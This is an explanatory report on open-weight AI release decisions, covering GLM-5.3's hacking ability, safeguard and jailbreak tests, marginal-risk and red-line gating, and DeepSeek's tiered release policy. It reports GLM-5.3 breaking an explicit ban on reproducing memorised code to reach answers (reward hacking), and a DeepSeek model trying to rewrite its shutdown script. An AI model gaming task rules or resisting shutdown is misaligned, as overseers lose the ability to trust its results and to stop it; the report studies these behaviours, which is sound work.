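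AISI estimated from these results that the lag is four to seven months. It had earlier estimated a lag of six to ten months from unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them and because a model can get stuck on one through poor planning as well as poor hacking. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates what the open models can do, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

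AISI warned that the estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the hosting company Donweb's blog, that CAISI placed the model about four months behind the American frontier. Barry estimated six to seven months. Some disagreement is expected because the two estimates use different tests, and defenders would be wise to plan on the shorter figure.

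AISI regards the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get an unrestricted equivalent. Anthropic had tried to use it that way by giving Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much protection this provided depends on how many of the fixes people installed before August.

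### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over harm

Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It held the weights back for two weeks of further testing and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after Z.ai released them, Anthropic published a much more critical assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

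Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models and stands to gain if customers or governments come to see open models as dangerous. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the measurements closely rather than rely on the headline.

Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Blanco also reports that on 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

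Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day, though the expert gave it less than an hour of attention in total. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This is one case, but it is closer to real use than the benchmarks are.

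Success rates from different testers are hard to compare. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the best models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the 41 flaws, far more often than Mythos Preview built complete exploits in Anthropic's runs. The models, software and budgets may all have differed. Comparing two models within one tester's results is safer, and GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were close in such a comparison.

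To test safeguards, Anthropic tried three kinds of attack in simulations. They got GLM-5.3 to cooperate 64%, 92% and 100% of the time, but none worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco, following the news site The Decoder, adds that the simulation executed no code, so these rates measure the model's willingness to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded.

The 100% figure came from a modified copy of GLM-5.3. Nobody outside Anthropic can modify a copy of Claude, so this part of the comparison reflects Claude's closed weights more than better training. It still fairly describes what an attacker would face in each case.

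Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, other groups could check Anthropic's claims about the model. CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive cyber abilities, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, each a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once each and refused none. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Completing a scenario at least once doesn't show how reliably the model can do it, but the result is consistent with the others.

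The Mythos Preview half of Anthropic's comparison is harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic restricted access to that model. CAISI has tested it, but most researchers can't. Still, several testers have now produced good evidence that GLM-5.3 is very capable, though that evidence doesn't establish how much harm will follow.

Nathan Lambert addressed that question on 6 October in his newsletter, Interconnects. By Blanco's account, he accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold of ability that people associated with Mythos. But he sees little public evidence that anything changed in the month or more after the weights came out, and thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. He suspects that if Mythos itself had leaked as an open model, there would have been more incidents but no sudden change, and the world would have been more or less fine. He also points out that the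 public record links most known attacks involving AI to closed models.

This is a good argument against the prediction of a disaster within weeks, but a weaker one against the worry that harm will build up slowly. Attackers need time to build tools around a new model, victims need time to notice, and investigators may never find out which model an attacker used. Lambert says he has a lot to learn about how cybersecurity works in practice and that the real answer will take years.

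Differences in reporting also weaken his point about closed models. A company that hosts a model can report the abuse it sees, but nobody has comparable records for a downloaded one. The public record would therefore contain more attacks involving closed models even if attackers used both kinds equally often.

### Breaking the rules of the test

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The researchers added vulnerabilities to open-source code, asked the model to find them, and reviewed transcripts of successful runs. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of these runs, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, either as an early clue or as support for something it had already found.

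No instruction forbade this, and Irregular has seen closed models do it too. But it makes the scores harder to interpret. Even without internet access, a model that has memorized the original code has an advantage it wouldn't have on a company's private software. Other tests that use public code, including ExploitBench, could have a similar weakness.

In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by getting around the rules of the task. They warn that a developer who rewards only correct answers in training may strengthen this behavior.

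Pogorelec doesn't say how often the violations occurred, and one company's tests are limited evidence. If they are representative, though, users would want this fault fixed, unlike a missing refusal. Z.ai can't replace the copies people already have, so each organisation has to look for the problem itself. Irregular recommends testing how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy, and monitoring its reasoning as well as its answers.

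### What developers disclose

Outside testing is easier to interpret when the developer has published its own results. Most developers put these in a model card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and limits and the tests the developer ran. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported GLM-5.2's scores for coding and other general abilities, but none for cybersecurity, agent hijacking or safeguards.

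OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, by contrast, covered biology and cybersecurity and described tests on maliciously fine-tuned versions. A developer can therefore release weights and still report its safety testing in detail. But OpenAI is a large developer that also makes closed models and has an established safety process, and few other open-weight developers have published anything similar.

Z.ai disclosed more about its next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Z.ai published scores on ExploitBench and on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Axios reports a CyberGym score of 84.5%, higher than Claude Fable 5's. These scores help people assess the risk, but they are also good advertising for a coding model. Developers have less commercial reason to publish refusal rates and scores after hostile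 retraining, which are much less flattering.

A safety framework, unlike a model card, commits a company in advance to certain tests and responses. Open and closed developers differ most clearly in their use of these frameworks, since few of the main open-weight publishers appear in METR's comparison of company policies. Z.ai has since written a framework with Concordia AI, but outsiders can hold the company to it only if it publishes its test results.

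Closed developers also leave out information, as OpenAI did when METR asked about its biology thresholds. Outsiders often cannot fill such gaps for a hosted model, but when the weights are open they can at least produce the missing scores themselves, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 and Concordia AI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

But the weights don't reveal what the developer knew when it decided to publish, what level of risk it would have considered too high, or what it removed from the training data. If an open-weight developer discloses only a little, these are probably the most valuable facts to include, because nobody else can supply them.

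### How late the results come

Most of the 2026 assessments appeared after the weights were already public:

| Model | Tester | Date of results | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July | 31 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 23 July | 4 days before the planned release of the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 17 September | About 3 weeks after |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 29 September | About 1 month after |
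| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | By 30 October | About 2 months after |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | About 2 months after |

These results came quickly for such complicated tests. But Blanco reports that, according to Anthropic, several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within days of the release. Anyone who wanted such a copy could already have had one by the time CAISI published its findings.

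The Kimi K3 assessment is the exception, because it came out four days before Moonshot published the weights, while the company still had sole control of them. Four days is very little time to retrain a model or even to seriously discuss delaying it. The findings might not have justified a delay anyway, since K3 was well behind the best closed models. But if the testers had found something alarming, they would have had no power to stop the release and little time to persuade anyone to delay it.

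One remedy is for developers to give outsiders access earlier. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and Thinking Machines had four outside testers for Inkling. But testers then need the developer's cooperation, so they lose some of the independence that open weights would have given them. The developer chooses who takes part and may also influence what they can publish.

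Launching a model as a hosted service some weeks before releasing the weights is a partial solution. Anyone can then pay to test the model, but they can't retrain it or examine its internals. To allow that, the developer would have to let a few testers work with the weights on secured machines. A government institute seems the best candidate, since it can protect the weights and doesn't sell a competing model. The developer should say before testing begins which results would make it postpone the release.

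Tests after publication are still worth running. Companies that host open models can use the results to decide which ones to offer and what filters to add, and businesses can use them to choose a model. Security teams learn which attacks to expect and roughly when. Z.ai can also use the findings on GLM-5.3 when it trains the next model, whose weights it has not yet released.

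## Deciding whether the weights can be published

Frontier companies use deployment gating, in which they set a threshold in advance and compare a model's test results with it to decide whether and how to release the model. Developers of open-weight models can do this too, but they have fewer options when a model fails. Developers disagree about whether the threshold should be a fixed level of risk or depend on what others have already published.

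### How a deployment gate works

METR (2025) outlines how a company safety framework usually works. The company compares its risk assessment results with a set of risk tiers, checks whether its safeguards are effective enough for the level of risk it found, and then decides whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

A hosted model above the threshold can still be deployed if filters, account checks and monitoring reduce the risk enough. This is why OpenAI can sell access to its GPT-5.6 models, which it treats as High.

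| Test result | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Release | Publish the weights |
| Above it, with strong safeguards on the server | Release with safeguards | No equivalent |
| Above it, with weak safeguards | Restrict or hold back | Hold back the weights, or change the model and test it again |

"Release with safeguards" has no direct open-weight equivalent when the safeguards run on a server, because a downloader can leave them out. Suppose *R* is the risk from the unguarded model and *s* is the share of that risk that the server's safeguards remove. Then:

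remaining risk = *R* × (1 − *s*)

For anyone who runs the weights without the safeguards, *s* is zero.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a test by Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters on, a 70% reduction. If DeepSeek had set a hypothetical limit of 20% for this behaviour, the hosted service would have passed but the weights would have failed.

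In that test, the model behaved harmfully with no malicious user involved. A business that downloaded the weights for ordinary work would get the 40% version unless it added its own filters.

A developer whose model fails the open-weight test can still host it, publish a weaker model instead, or try to remove the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent recently said they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). After any such change, the developer has to test the model again and check whether users can restore what was removed.

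An open-weight developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so it should reject some doubtful releases that the developer of a hosted model could approve and correct later.

### Marginal risk and red lines

One way to set the threshold is by marginal risk, which compares the world with the release to the world without it:

Δ*R* = *R*(with the release) − *R*(without the release)

Here *R* is the expected harm over some period, calculated by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding the results. A developer using this rule publishes the weights if Δ*R* is small enough, no matter how high the risk already is.

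The other way is to set a red line, a fixed level of risk that the developer says it will not exceed. Under this rule, the developer would not publish a model above the line even if other companies had already released similar ones.

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in this debate largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Critics of open models often showed that a model could give harmful information but didn't check whether a search engine would give the same information. The researchers proposed that anyone claiming a risk should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk open models add, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. For many kinds of misuse, they found too little research to estimate the marginal risk.

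Developers have since used the idea mostly to justify releases. OpenAI used it to argue for publishing gpt-oss, on which Wallace and colleagues had run their worst-case tests. The idea also appears in security rules. In another outline, METR (2025) requires protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

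The estimated marginal risk of publishing the weights depends heavily on what the developer counts as available to attackers without the release. Counting hosted models makes the risk look smaller, but an attacker who uses a hosted model has to get past its safeguards and may lose the account. A fair comparison would use what attackers can get from a hosted model, which is usually less than its full ability.

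The risk added by publishing a model also depends on what other developers will release later. Suppose that publishing a model adds one unit of risk a month, and that a competitor will publish an equivalent in four months regardless. Over a year, the release adds four units rather than twelve. But this calculation relies on predicting when the competitor will publish, and a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to predict an early date.

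Red lines avoid these problems, but someone has to decide where to draw them, with little evidence about how much harm a given ability causes. A line set at a level of risk also needs regular reassessment, because the same model becomes less dangerous when defences improve. A line set at a test score is easier to apply, but it may keep blocking a model after the danger has passed.

### How small steps can reach a red line

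The main weakness of marginal risk is that many small additions can produce a large one. Suppose the best open-weight model stands at 60 on some scale of risk, the red line is at 100, and each release may add up to 5 to the best existing open model. Every developer follows the rule and uses its full allowance. After eight releases, the best open model stands at

60 + 8 × 5 = 100

and the ninth would cross the line, although it adds no more than any of the others did.

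In general, if the best open model starts at *B*, the red line is at *L* and each release may add *d*, it takes (*L* − *B*) / *d* releases to reach the line. Halving the allowance to 2.5 would double the number of releases from eight to sixteen. If a new record-holder appeared every three months, the industry would reach the line in four years instead of two. A stricter marginal rule therefore delays the drift but doesn't prevent it.

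One remedy is to limit the total increase from a fixed starting point as well as the increase from each release. The table applies three rules to the same example: a marginal limit of 5, a cumulative limit of 20 above the starting level of 60, and the red line at 100.

| Release | Change in the best open model | Marginal limit | Cumulative limit | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 to 65 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
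| Fourth | 75 to 80 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fifth | 80 to 85 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ninth | 100 to 105 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| One large jump instead | 60 to 90 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last row shows why a red line isn't enough either. A model that jumps from 60 to 90 stays under the line, but defenders who had prepared for 65 would face something much worse. A marginal limit would block its release. The rules catch different mistakes, so a careful developer would want its model to pass all of them.

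Drift can happen without any company behaving badly. If four developers made two releases each, each would add 10 points and could honestly call its contribution modest. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights, and they point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Without a shared limit, the developer that allows itself the largest steps determines how fast the baseline rises for everyone else.

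Open releases can also make later models easier to build. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its Inkling model. An assessment limited to criminal misuse of Kimi K2.5 would have missed this effect, which isn't necessarily harmful but is part of what the release changes.

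The example assumes that developers can measure risk in points. In practice they mostly measure ability, and equal gains in ability don't always bring equal gains in risk. A model that can help with nine of the ten hard steps in making a weapon might be of little use to a novice, while one that can help with all ten might be very dangerous. A developer that allowed the same five-point gain in ability with each release could therefore add far more risk with a later one than an earlier one.

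Better defences could offset some of the drift. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today may become less risky as the world around it changes, so the company could release the weights later. If defences improved enough between releases to offset five points of risk, the risk in the example would stay at 60. That is possible in cybersecurity, where people can patch software quickly, but harder to imagine in biology.

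### When others have already published something similar

Some developers will object that withholding a model prevents little if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. A criminal would use the other model, while researchers and businesses would lose the benefits of the new one. This is a good argument where a true equivalent exists. Δ*R* is then close to zero, and a red line that blocked the release would sacrifice those benefits and achieve very little.

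However, two models with the same test scores may not be equally risky to release. One might run on a laptop while the other needs expensive servers, and one might gain much more from hostile fine-tuning. Thinking Machines accepts that showing that a model doesn't advance the dangerous-capability frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, accessibility or ease of customisation would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

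The objection also doesn't help whichever developer crosses the line first. In the drift example, the developer planning the ninth release can't point to an equally dangerous open model, because the best one is at 100 and its own would be at 105. It can only say that someone else will release one soon. That may well be true, but withholding the weights would still give defenders some time, and the developer has to argue that this time isn't worth having.

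Once one company has crossed a red line, all the others can cite that as a reason to cross it too. A red line is therefore most useful for the developer in the lead, and it loses much of its practical effect if even one capable competitor ignores it. This is a good argument for common limits across companies, but a weaker one for a leading developer to abandon its own limit, since that would bring about the situation it fears.

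Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. They warn against treating the absence of a widespread catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. A strict version of this rule would probably block most strong open models, because nobody can prove what millions of downloaders will do. A more workable version would require proof only from a developer about to release a model that goes well beyond what is already public.

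### Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling

The decision to publish Inkling is the most fully explained recent use of marginal risk. Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The model takes text, images and audio and produces text. The company previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, at the same time but held back that version's weights until the company had finished testing.

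The company's own tests covered three areas:

- dangerous knowledge and skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the model could use what it knew in realistic settings;
- broader misuse, both through direct requests for harmful content and when the model was working with tools;
- harmful requests in text, images and audio, in 17 languages, each paired with a harmless request that looked similar.

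In all three, Thinking Machines reports that Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI checked whether the model broke the developer's rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

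For each area, Thinking Machines reports either that the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models, or that they found safeguards not meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The finding about safeguards is much less reassuring, because existing open models can have poor safeguards, and a model could match them and still be unsafe.

Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests for dangerous abilities. The retrained versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to other open-weight models. From all this, Thinking Machines judged that publishing Inkling probably wouldn't add significantly to the danger from models that people could already download.

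This conclusion seems reasonable for Inkling. The company says that Inkling isn't among the most capable models and that people could already download others as strong or stronger in the dangerous fields. Baseline drift isn't much of a worry here either, because a release moves the baseline only if it surpasses the best open model.

The evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests, though. In explaining the decision, Thinking Machines describes results as "in line with" or "comparable to" those of other models without giving scores, so readers can't judge how close the results were. The fine-tuning also seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, while OpenAI also trained its model to improve at biology and hacking. An attacker who did the same might make Inkling more dangerous than these tests showed.

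The company also didn't say what absolute level of danger would have stopped the release. It knows that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and it lists unanswered questions, including what evidence should justify wider access and what changes should pause it. It plans to publish criteria for access and conditions for stopping. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what it would do with a model slightly more dangerous than anything already public.

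### Meta's framework

Meta had already announced thresholds for both open and closed releases. Its February 2025 framework defined three levels of risk, based on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. It would not release a model that would give significant help without enabling the whole attack. Below that level, it could release a model with suitable mitigations.

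The word "uniquely" makes these thresholds depend on marginal risk, so they are not fixed red lines. If attackers can already do something with other tools, a new model doesn't uniquely enable it. As existing models become more capable, fewer new ones could meet that condition, so the top threshold could become harder to cross even while the total danger grows. The middle threshold is more useful for an open-weight developer because it can block a release before the model can support a complete attack.

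People outside Meta can't easily check whether it applied the thresholds well. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the company had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, and that the framework contained no commitment to public disclosure. Meta may have done a thorough assessment in private.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, whose models are among the strongest with open weights, has tried to combine marginal risk with red lines. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of an internal policy for deciding which models it would host and which it would let people download. The next day 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek did not explain the removal, and it is unclear whether the published version of the policy is in force. The document's contents are still available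 in press reports and users' saved copies.

DeepSeek says in the document that it remains committed to open weights, and describes the policy as a way to manage the risks of open release while preserving the benefits.

#### Separate approval and four kinds of risk

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, reports that DeepSeek assesses hosting a model and publishing its weights separately. A model it approves for its website and API therefore doesn't automatically qualify for download.

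The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological weapons;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or influential decision-makers;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model.

DeepSeek includes loss of control, which the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai leaves out. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a report for the Beijing News, lists some of the behaviour that DeepSeek places under this heading, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

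In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They must also run tests without safeguards on every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish.

Developers of a hosted model can reasonably consider its tendencies separately from its abilities, because a model that can deceive people but rarely does is less worrying than one that often does. For published weights, a good result on tendencies helps predict accidents among ordinary users but is weak evidence of what a malicious user could make the model do.

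#### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted models, and places it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each area of risk, since a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best available at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
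| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after release.

The red-line analysis draws on a framework published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It covers five red lines across the four areas, as well as where people would use the model, who might cause harm and which abilities would make that harm possible. An L3 model can pass only if the remaining risk is far enough below the red line and DeepSeek has recorded the margin internally.

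The fullest account of the policy is 程's (2026) article for the technology site Zhidongxi, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. Recording cumulative contribution could help with drift, because evaluators would have to consider the total effect of many releases as well as the latest addition. How much it helps will depend on where they start counting and whether a high total can stop a release.

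If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists its options as pausing the release, changing the version of the model or removing the dangerous capability.

#### Who decides

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks they're needed. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

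That separation should make it harder for a release team to soften an inconvenient result. The final decision still isn't independent, because the committee members work for a company that benefits from releasing its models, and some of them work on the product. A permanent outside member with access to the full results would be a better check than experts invited at the company's discretion.

DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In it, the company will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the areas of risk, summarise the results (including any outside tests) and give its reasons for release. That would be much more than Z.ai disclosed with GLM-5.2.

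#### What the policy leaves undefined

The biggest gap is how large the safety margin should be. 程 points out that nobody has settled how to quantify it and calls this an industry-wide problem. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full margin analyses. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model, and outsiders couldn't tell which had followed the policy.

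The standard for L2 is even less clear. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, but the published accounts include a required margin only for L3. An L2 model just below a red line might qualify for publication if the committee approved it. This gap matters because a leading open-weight developer should expect most of its best models to be L2, ahead of other open models but some months behind the hosted ones.

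A different weakness of L1 is that the red line stops being fixed once another company has crossed it. In the drift example, each release raises the level of the best open model, so any of those releases by DeepSeek would be at least L2 and would need a red-line analysis. But if another company published a model at 110, well past the red line of 100, a DeepSeek model at 108 would be L1 and could be released after a standard assessment. DeepSeek would then have accepted the argument that withholding such a model prevents little, which is a defensible position.

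Requiring a red-line analysis for every model above some absolute level of ability, whatever its tier, would easily close this gap. DeepSeek could still publish a model because an equivalent was available, but it would have to give that reason openly and show that the two models were equivalent.

The accounts of the tests describe removing service-level safeguards but don't mention hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek might do this as part of the red-line analysis, but a policy written for open weights should require it.

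The comparison with hosted models may also be less precise than the tiers make it appear. DeepSeek compares its models with frontier models available through APIs, whose filters may block some of the test questions. If so, DeepSeek would underestimate those models and sometimes put its own in L3 when it belonged in L2, which is an error on the side of caution.

刘 doubts whether companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek could face this conflict quite soon. Its most capable models are the ones developers most want to download and the ones most likely to need a red-line analysis. If the policy still applies, the model card for the company's next major release should contain the promised confirmation and the reasons for publishing the weights.

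## Staged access, licences and weight security

A developer that is unsure about publishing a model can widen access in steps, for example from vetted partners to a hosted service to public weights. DeepSeek's policy calls for the company to consider a staged release for models that would match or surpass the best open-weight models. During the early steps, the developer has as much control over users as a company that never publishes its weights. It loses that control when the weights become public, so the early steps help only through what people do before then.

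### Access control on a hosted model

Companies ask ordinary customers for little more than contact and payment details to open an account, but ask for more before unlocking riskier abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Anyone can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen report that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. A vetted security firm can get help that the public version would refuse, and Anthropic knows who asked for it.

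Accounts also allow rate limits, which matter because attackers often succeed by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their hardest hacking puzzles. If a hosted service allowed ten long runs a day (an invented figure), one account would need 37 days to make 367 attempts at a single challenge, and the company would have a record of every failure. Someone with the weights and enough hardware could make all 367 attempts at once.

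The last resort is a ban, which works best against people who can't easily get another account. That is a good reason to check identities first. Even then, Solaiman and colleagues list stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's account, among the risks of hosted access. Account controls slow misuse and make it easier to trace, but they don't prevent it entirely.

A developer can run all of these controls before publishing the weights and keep them on its own service afterwards, but they have no effect on anyone who downloads the model. Early users' findings and fixes remain useful.

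### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company's statement that selected security partners would "first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings". The weights were to follow two weeks later.

Other people could use the model alongside those partners. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, and developers could pay to use the API. The business news site KrASIA reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for partners and verified users. In effect, Z.ai ran two hosted stages at the same time, one for vetted users and one for anyone willing to pay.

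On the same day, Z.ai opened a public register of security flaws found with its GLM models. The Italian IT company Noze (2026) read the register on 18 August and counted 2,436 findings, 1,097 of them rated critical or high, in 269 open-source projects. Clouditera Security had submitted 1,364 of the findings, and university laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai had submitted several hundred more.

These numbers are weak evidence of what the two weeks achieved. Axios reported more than 2,400 flaws on the day of the announcement, so people had already found nearly all of them. By 18 August only 53 were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which keeps the details secret, normally to give the software's maintainers time to fix it.

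Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. In *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, Cornelißen (2026) argues that hardware is now the main limit on who can run the model. It takes up 1,508 GB at full precision and 217 GB in its most compressed form, which loses a good deal of quality. A computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a 467 GB version. Cornelißen doubts that the release lowered the barrier for attackers much, since anyone who can afford such a machine could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model.

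The point about money is fair, but a provider can filter and log the use of a hosted account, and can ban the user. Cornelißen acknowledges that nobody can block a model running on its user's own machine.

### What two weeks can achieve

In two weeks, a developer can repeat its safety tests, try new jailbreaks and add some refusal training. Partners can scan their own code and learn what kinds of attack to expect. This is especially useful to a company that can find and fix a flaw in its own software and update its servers without waiting for anyone else.

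Open-source software takes much longer to patch. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

That is 532 more patches in 164 days, or about 45 every two weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need about eleven months to patch the 1,097 critical and high findings in Z.ai's register. This estimate is rough because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, many projects can work in parallel, and maintainers may fix the worst flaws first. On the other hand, a patch protects only the people who install it, and the estimate leaves out the time they take to do so.

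Giving more people access to the model wouldn't necessarily speed this up. Noze cites an experiment in which the CyberGym researchers' automated search for new flaws produced 759 crashes. After checking these by hand, they confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux kernel maintainers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities in each release, up from roughly 500. But if a preview produces reports faster than people can check them, it mostly adds to the backlog.

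Two weeks therefore gives a prepared company a modest head start and does very little for everyone who depends on volunteers' software.

Z.ai seems to have decided by itself that GLM-5.3 had passed its safety assessment. In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), the company describes two additional weeks of comprehensive safety assessment before the release but doesn't mention outside approval. It had also announced the release timetable before finishing the assessment. Z.ai could presumably have postponed the release if something had gone badly wrong, but it hadn't said what would count as such a problem. Cornelißen writes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, though he gives Z.ai credit for delaying at all, since it usually publishes quickly.

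Announcing a date lets security teams plan for it and keeps the developer from quietly turning a short delay into a permanent one. Thinking Machines prefers to widen access only when the evidence supports it, but quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. A developer can combine the two approaches by announcing the earliest date on which it might publish and requiring an outside tester to confirm certain results before it does.

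### Project Glasswing

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, the company started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic did not set a date for wider access. In June, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the company planned to keep adding organisations and to find other ways of giving trusted partners access.

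This arrangement has an advantage over Z.ai's. If a partner misuses the model or testers find a new danger, Anthropic can stop adding partners or cut off existing ones. It can also wait for patches. Z.ai could do these things for only two weeks.

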